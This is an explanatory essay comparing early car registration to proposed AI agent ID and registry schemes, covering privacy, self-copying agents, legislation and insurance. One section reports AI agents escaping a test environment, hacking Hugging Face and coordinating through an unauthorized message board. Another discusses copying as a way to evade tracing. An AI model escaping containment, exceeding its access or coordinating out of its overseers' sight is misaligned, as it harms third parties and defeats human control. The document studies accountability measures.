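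A genuine ID can also contain wrong information. By April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that describes the system. Certificates from outside companies may also be unreliable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

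### Voluntary IDs and compulsory plates

Massachusetts fined people who drove without registering, and its courts later took away most of their right to sue after a crash. Chan and his co-authors ask for much less. *Visibility into AI Agents* does not advocate immediate implementation. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends limited trials where agents could have a large impact, such as making financial transactions or contacting people. A service could limit requests from agents without IDs, but it should still give them access. Chan and his co-authors think governments could require IDs for large bank transactions, but that a universal requirement might not be justified.

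This doesn't quite fit the scam-call case, in which the phone company may have to turn away agents without IDs for the trace to work. In a short talk, *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, Chan imagined a stricter arrangement in which websites use anti-bot software to block every agent that lacks a valid ID. He called enforcement an important open question.

Chan told Filan that he likes measures that people can scale up or down as evidence comes in. People who expect little trouble from agents might accept an ID with no information about the user. If agents turned out to cause a lot of harm, there would be a stronger case for tying each one to an accountable user. He contrasted this with a switch for shutting down any agent by its ID, which would be hard to remove once companies had built it in and which a government might misuse. Cars never went through an anonymous stage, since Paris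 required the owner's name and address on the plate from the start.

Agents that people run themselves, on their own or rented computers, have no deployer to issue an ID or keep logs. Chan and colleagues suggest a service modeled on Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that automatically issues security certificates to websites, so that people who run their own agents aren't shut out of services that require IDs. But Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address, not who the applicant is, so a similar service for agents could issue valid IDs that can't be traced to anyone.

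*Visibility into AI Agents* describes a stricter option, in which companies that rent out computing power could ask customers who run agents on a large scale to prove that they use identifiers or similar measures. The authors concede that a few companies dominate this market, and that monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

IDs create privacy risks even when they contain no name. Websites could record the same identifier on every visit, as they do with cookies, and learn a lot about the user's preferences. Hackers could steal the deployer's database of IDs and accounts, or a government could force the deployer to hand over names. Services might also rank users and unfairly turn some away. If most agents dealt only with agents that have IDs, people might have little choice but to use one, even if no law required it. Encrypted websites became the norm in a similar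 way, without a central authority enforcing it, as browsers warned people about unencrypted sites.

In a later post, *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects private companies to build most of these systems because the systems make agents more useful. He thinks the only task that clearly requires governments is providing access to systems that verify official IDs. Otherwise, he wants governments to monitor how well the private systems work, including whether companies build rival ID systems that accept only their own agents. Massachusetts avoided that problem in 1903 by making the plates and keeping the register itself. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to assess whether identity frameworks for agents would be effective or practical at scale.

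## Agent registration proposals of 2026 and the limits of the comparison

Chan used the license plate as a passing illustration, but in August 2026 Gillian Hadfield, Dan Hendrycks and Leo Wu compared a full design to one. They proposed an identifier that, "like a license plate", means little on its own but lets people trace an agent through a registry. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Hendrycks and Wu work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The design came out of a workshop they held that month with 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies.

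An agent would register with a third-party registry, which would tie it to its principal. The registry would issue the agent a pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID), which would show that a responsible legal person exists without revealing that person's identity. The agent would also file a profile listing the AI models it runs on, the company that provides it, its principal, what it may do and who authorized that.

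A business that deals with the agent then decides how much to check. It can ignore identity, confirm only that the PPID exists, or ask the registry for particular items in the profile. A florist might not check anything for a $30 bouquet, while a bank could require proof of authority and the principal's name before moving a large sum. If the agent causes harm, a court can order the release of information the registry has kept confidential.

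Checking is optional, and Hadfield and colleagues think the scheme could start without a new law or government body. That makes it easier to launch, but the scheme does little for a victim who never chose to deal with the agent, like a pedestrian hit by a car. Hadfield had already written in February, in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), that private registries can only manage relationships between the parties to a transaction and the registry's own members, so protecting third parties requires a public registry.

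Hadfield's February paper, which cites car registration as a precedent, also describes stricter checking. Anyone who transacts with an agent would have a legal duty to verify its registration. The government could then revoke a dangerous agent's registration, and businesses would have to stop dealing with it. She calls this a form of "off-switch".

None of this ensures there is money to pay a victim. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) partly addresses this with three tiers of registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds defined attributes and legal protections, including limited liability, to encourage people to sign up. Full registration requires a surety bond, which is a guarantor's promise to pay up to a fixed sum, and a contract for resolving disputes. Werbach expects the resulting information to make an insurance market possible without a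 government mandate.

Bonds were never popular with Massachusetts motorists. Limited liability would also do the opposite of New York's 1924 law, which expanded car owners' liability. Werbach would let courts disregard the limit in some cases, but a voluntary scheme will probably attract careful operators first, because they have the least to fear from being traceable.

### The AI AGENT Act would register providers

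Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. It would give people the right to use an agent of their choice on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) puts the duty to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on the provider, the company or person that operates or offers the agents. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, describes the introduced bill in the same way. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Warner's office, is therefore misleading when it describes an FTC registry "for trusted AI agents".

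This is more like the single number that early Massachusetts car dealers used for all their vehicles than like an ordinary plate. The FTC would know that a company runs agents, but its register wouldn't show which agent placed an order or for whom. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reported that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity, but the draft doesn't explicitly require this. It directs the FTC to write rules for verifying that a request is made on a user's behalf, and directs a federal standards agency to find or develop ways to verify an agent's identity.

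The draft requires agents to keep real-time records of what they do for the user, who can ask to see the records or tell the agent to delete them. A fraudster could therefore have his own agent's records erased before a victim complained. Providers could register by vouching for themselves, and the FTC would have 180 days to evaluate each registration. It could later revoke the registration of a provider that broke its duties, which include protecting users' data and acting in their interests. Platforms could refuse agents whose providers had not registered.

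Davis Wright Tremaine points out two larger gaps. The bill does not cover an agent that takes over a user's web browser and acts as if it were the user. It also does not settle who bears the loss when an agent does something its user never authorized.

The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Warner introduced it, and there were no reports of further action by early December 2026. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a different Warner bill, which covered AI risk management and security (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

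### Agents that copy themselves

One number is enough for a car because it stays the same car for years, but an agent can copy itself, split into different versions or merge with another agent. *How to Count AIs* cites a Chinese system, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 sub-agents. If each of those directed 100 more, a single request would involve more than 10,000 agents. Hadfield and colleagues want IDs to work for agents that exist "for 20 milliseconds or 20 years". Checking a registry over the internet can easily take longer than 20 milliseconds, so the shortest-lived agents could be gone before the answer arrived.

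The best reply is that a victim needs to know only who is responsible for all the copies, not which one did the damage. *How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, calls this "thin" identity and separates it from the much harder task of deciding where one AI agent ends and another begins. The paper proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AIs would run. The A-corp would hold a digital certificate, which its managing AI would use to grant narrower permissions to the AIs under it. However many copies there were, each valid permission could be traced to the A-corp and its human owners.

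A business can check a signed permission like this without contacting the registry, which solves the problem of speed. But the business may then miss a recent revocation, which makes Hadfield's off-switch unreliable. Permissions that expire quickly would reduce this risk, though the agent would have to keep renewing them.

Merging is harder to deal with because if two people's agents merge, the new agent's ancestry record leads to both people but doesn't show who is responsible for what it does next. The law could hold both liable, but each would then answer for instructions they may never have seen.

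Copying also makes evasion easy. Arbel and his co-authors estimate that starting a new instance is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a company. They add that even honest users have a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace, because anyone who uses an agent risks being liable for what it does.

### Foreign agents and home-made agents

A Connecticut car had to physically enter Massachusetts, where a policeman could see its plate. But an agent in another country can contact an American business without passing any checkpoint, and its principal may be beyond the reach of American courts.

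Hadfield's proposal for registering advanced AI models suggests a way around this. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check that a model was registered, so a foreign developer would have to register to sell to them. The same rule could apply to agents. It would work well for an agent buying goods from an American company or opening an account at an American bank. It would do much less to stop an agent that phones pensioners to defraud them, because its targets can't be expected to check a registry.

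Countries would also need to recognize each other's registrations. A 1909 convention in Paris let cars travel abroad under their home registration, with an oval plate showing their country. The countries that signed already had broadly similar systems for registering cars, but no comparable systems exist yet for agents.

Warner's draft treats people who run agents on their own computers as providers, so they must register themselves. Similarly, a person who builds a car in a garage needs a plate to drive it. But the rule is harder to enforce for agents, because a home-made agent that works through a browser can look like an ordinary customer, whereas a car without a plate is conspicuous. Platforms could ask all visitors to prove that they are human or have a registered agent, but this would burden people who don't use agents.

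### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* dates the attack to 9–13 July and reports more than 17,600 hacking actions. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had contained the attack by then but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. They had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

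OpenAI made the connection partly by chance. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that on 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack without realizing that its own agents were behind it. On 19 July OpenAI was investigating a break-in on its own systems and started revoking the affected credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help revoke some Hugging Face credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

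Nobody used an agent ID in this trace, which weakens the claim that IDs are necessary. OpenAI searched its logs and told the victim what it found. An ID also probably would not have stopped the attack. Agents that break out of a test environment and exploit security flaws do not need a website to accept their credentials, and they have no reason to present an ID that identifies their operator.

But the case depended on a cooperative company. Hadfield and colleagues argue that a malicious operator would cover his tracks, and that agents with no human principal might hide on poorly monitored computers. Even in this case, Hugging Face dealt with an unknown attacker for days. An ID could have shortened that period if the computers running the test had automatically attached it to all outgoing traffic, and if the agents had been unable to tamper with the labeling or find a route around it. These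 agents had already got past the barriers meant to contain them.

The number of agents involved depends on whether one counts models or running copies. The Washington Examiner, which seems to have counted models, refers to two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. Davis Wright Tremaine cites an investigation by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, which counted about 700 running copies in the attack. More than 1,200 copies had used an unauthorized message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The difference hardly matters for liability, since all of the agents were OpenAI's. If 700 agents with 700 different users had coordinated this way, a register could have identified the users but not shown how to divide the blame among them.

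### What plates reveal about their owners

One privacy problem with license plates comes from the register. In many US states, anyone could once pay a small fee to get the name and address linked to a plate number. In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator obtained her address from California's motor vehicle records. Congress responded with the Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994, which bars state motor vehicle departments from releasing personal information except for fourteen permitted uses. Police, courts and insurers investigating a claim can still get it.

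The 1994 act restricts access to the register but does not stop anyone from photographing plates in the street. Because every observer sees the same number on a plate, a computer can join separate sightings into a record of where a car has been, even without the owner's name. Automatic plate readers now do this on a large scale. The California State Auditor reported in 2020 that Los Angeles police had stored 320 million plate images, and that 99.9% of them showed vehicles not on any police watch list at the time.

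More recently, two residents of Norfolk, Virginia, sued over the city's network of 176 license plate cameras. NBC News reported in 2025 that the cameras had logged one of them, Lee Schmidt, 526 times between 19 February and 2 July, or about four times a day. The same year, 404 Media reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety. Nobody in 1903 could have foreseen such a search, which police can run because cars still display a number that was designed for constables to write down.

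Pairwise identifiers are meant to prevent this kind of joining by having the agent show a different identifier to each business. OpenID Connect, a standard that many websites use for logins, describes one way to create them. The identity provider combines the website's address, the user's account number and a secret value, then puts them through a hash function, which turns them into a string that is practically impossible to reverse. The same website always gets the same string for that user, while other websites get different ones. Hadfield and colleagues don't specify a method for creating PPIDs.

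Suppose an agent with pairwise identifiers, a different one for each business, orders medicine from a pharmacy and books a hotel. The pharmacy can recognize the agent when it returns, but the pharmacy and the hotel can't match it by comparing their lists of identifiers. They may still be able to match it if it gave both of them the same email address or card number. Pairwise identifiers also make it harder for victims to discover that the same agent cheated them. Two people who saw the same license plate can work out that they saw the same car, but two businesses cheated by one agent would need the registry to tell them.

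The registry can still link a principal's PPIDs to each other, because it has a record of who is behind each one. If businesses query it, it can also record which business asked about which agent and when. Those queries could reveal more than a car's movements, because people may use agents for shopping, banking and private messages. A government that obtained the records could use them for mass surveillance without installing cameras.

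Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that central registries could expose sensitive information. They suggest leaving private data with a neutral third party, which would release it only through due process of law after an agent caused harm. Signed permissions that a business can check without contacting the registry would help more, since the registry would never learn about most transactions. The 1994 act is a reason to be cautious about relying on legal limits alone, because it came more than 90 years after the first state registers and its exceptions for government leave most official uses untouched.

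### Insurance for agents

An ID can lead to a principal who has no money, or to a company deliberately set up without any. Hadfield and colleagues warn that people could shift their own liability onto agents that have legal personhood. Argentina's Congress is considering a bill from President Javier Milei to create companies like the A-corp, and Delaware has a similar proposal.

The rules on who must pay are also unsettled. Senator Josh Hawley announced a bill in September 2026 that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged senators to go further and adopt strict liability for developers, under which a victim would not have to prove fault. An insurer would struggle to price a policy without knowing which rules will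 apply.

None of the registration proposals would require insurance for all agents, as Massachusetts did for cars. Warner's draft does not require insurance, and Werbach's bond applies only to the highest tier. Hadfield notes that agents with legal personhood would need assets or insurance to pay claims. A similar requirement already exists for one kind of AI system, the self-driving car. California requires companies that test self-driving vehicles on its roads to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds.

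In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that cover losses from AI tools that perform badly. But the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that three other insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

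Insurers worry most about a single fault that causes many losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an error by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at the same time.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 drivers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10,000 claim. It expects 100 claims a year, costing $1 million. If the accidents are independent, the number will rarely go above 130. Now suppose it covers 10,000 agents that run on the same model, with a 1% chance per year that a flaw in the model makes every agent cause a $10,000 loss. The expected cost is still $1 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $100 million in a bad one.

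Insurers can limit this by capping what they pay or by refusing to cover too many agents that share a model. For that they need to know which model each agent runs on, which is one of the items Hadfield and colleagues want in the agent's profile. Insurers could not learn from the profile whether the chance of a flaw is 1% or 10%, and at 10% the premium would have to be ten times as high.
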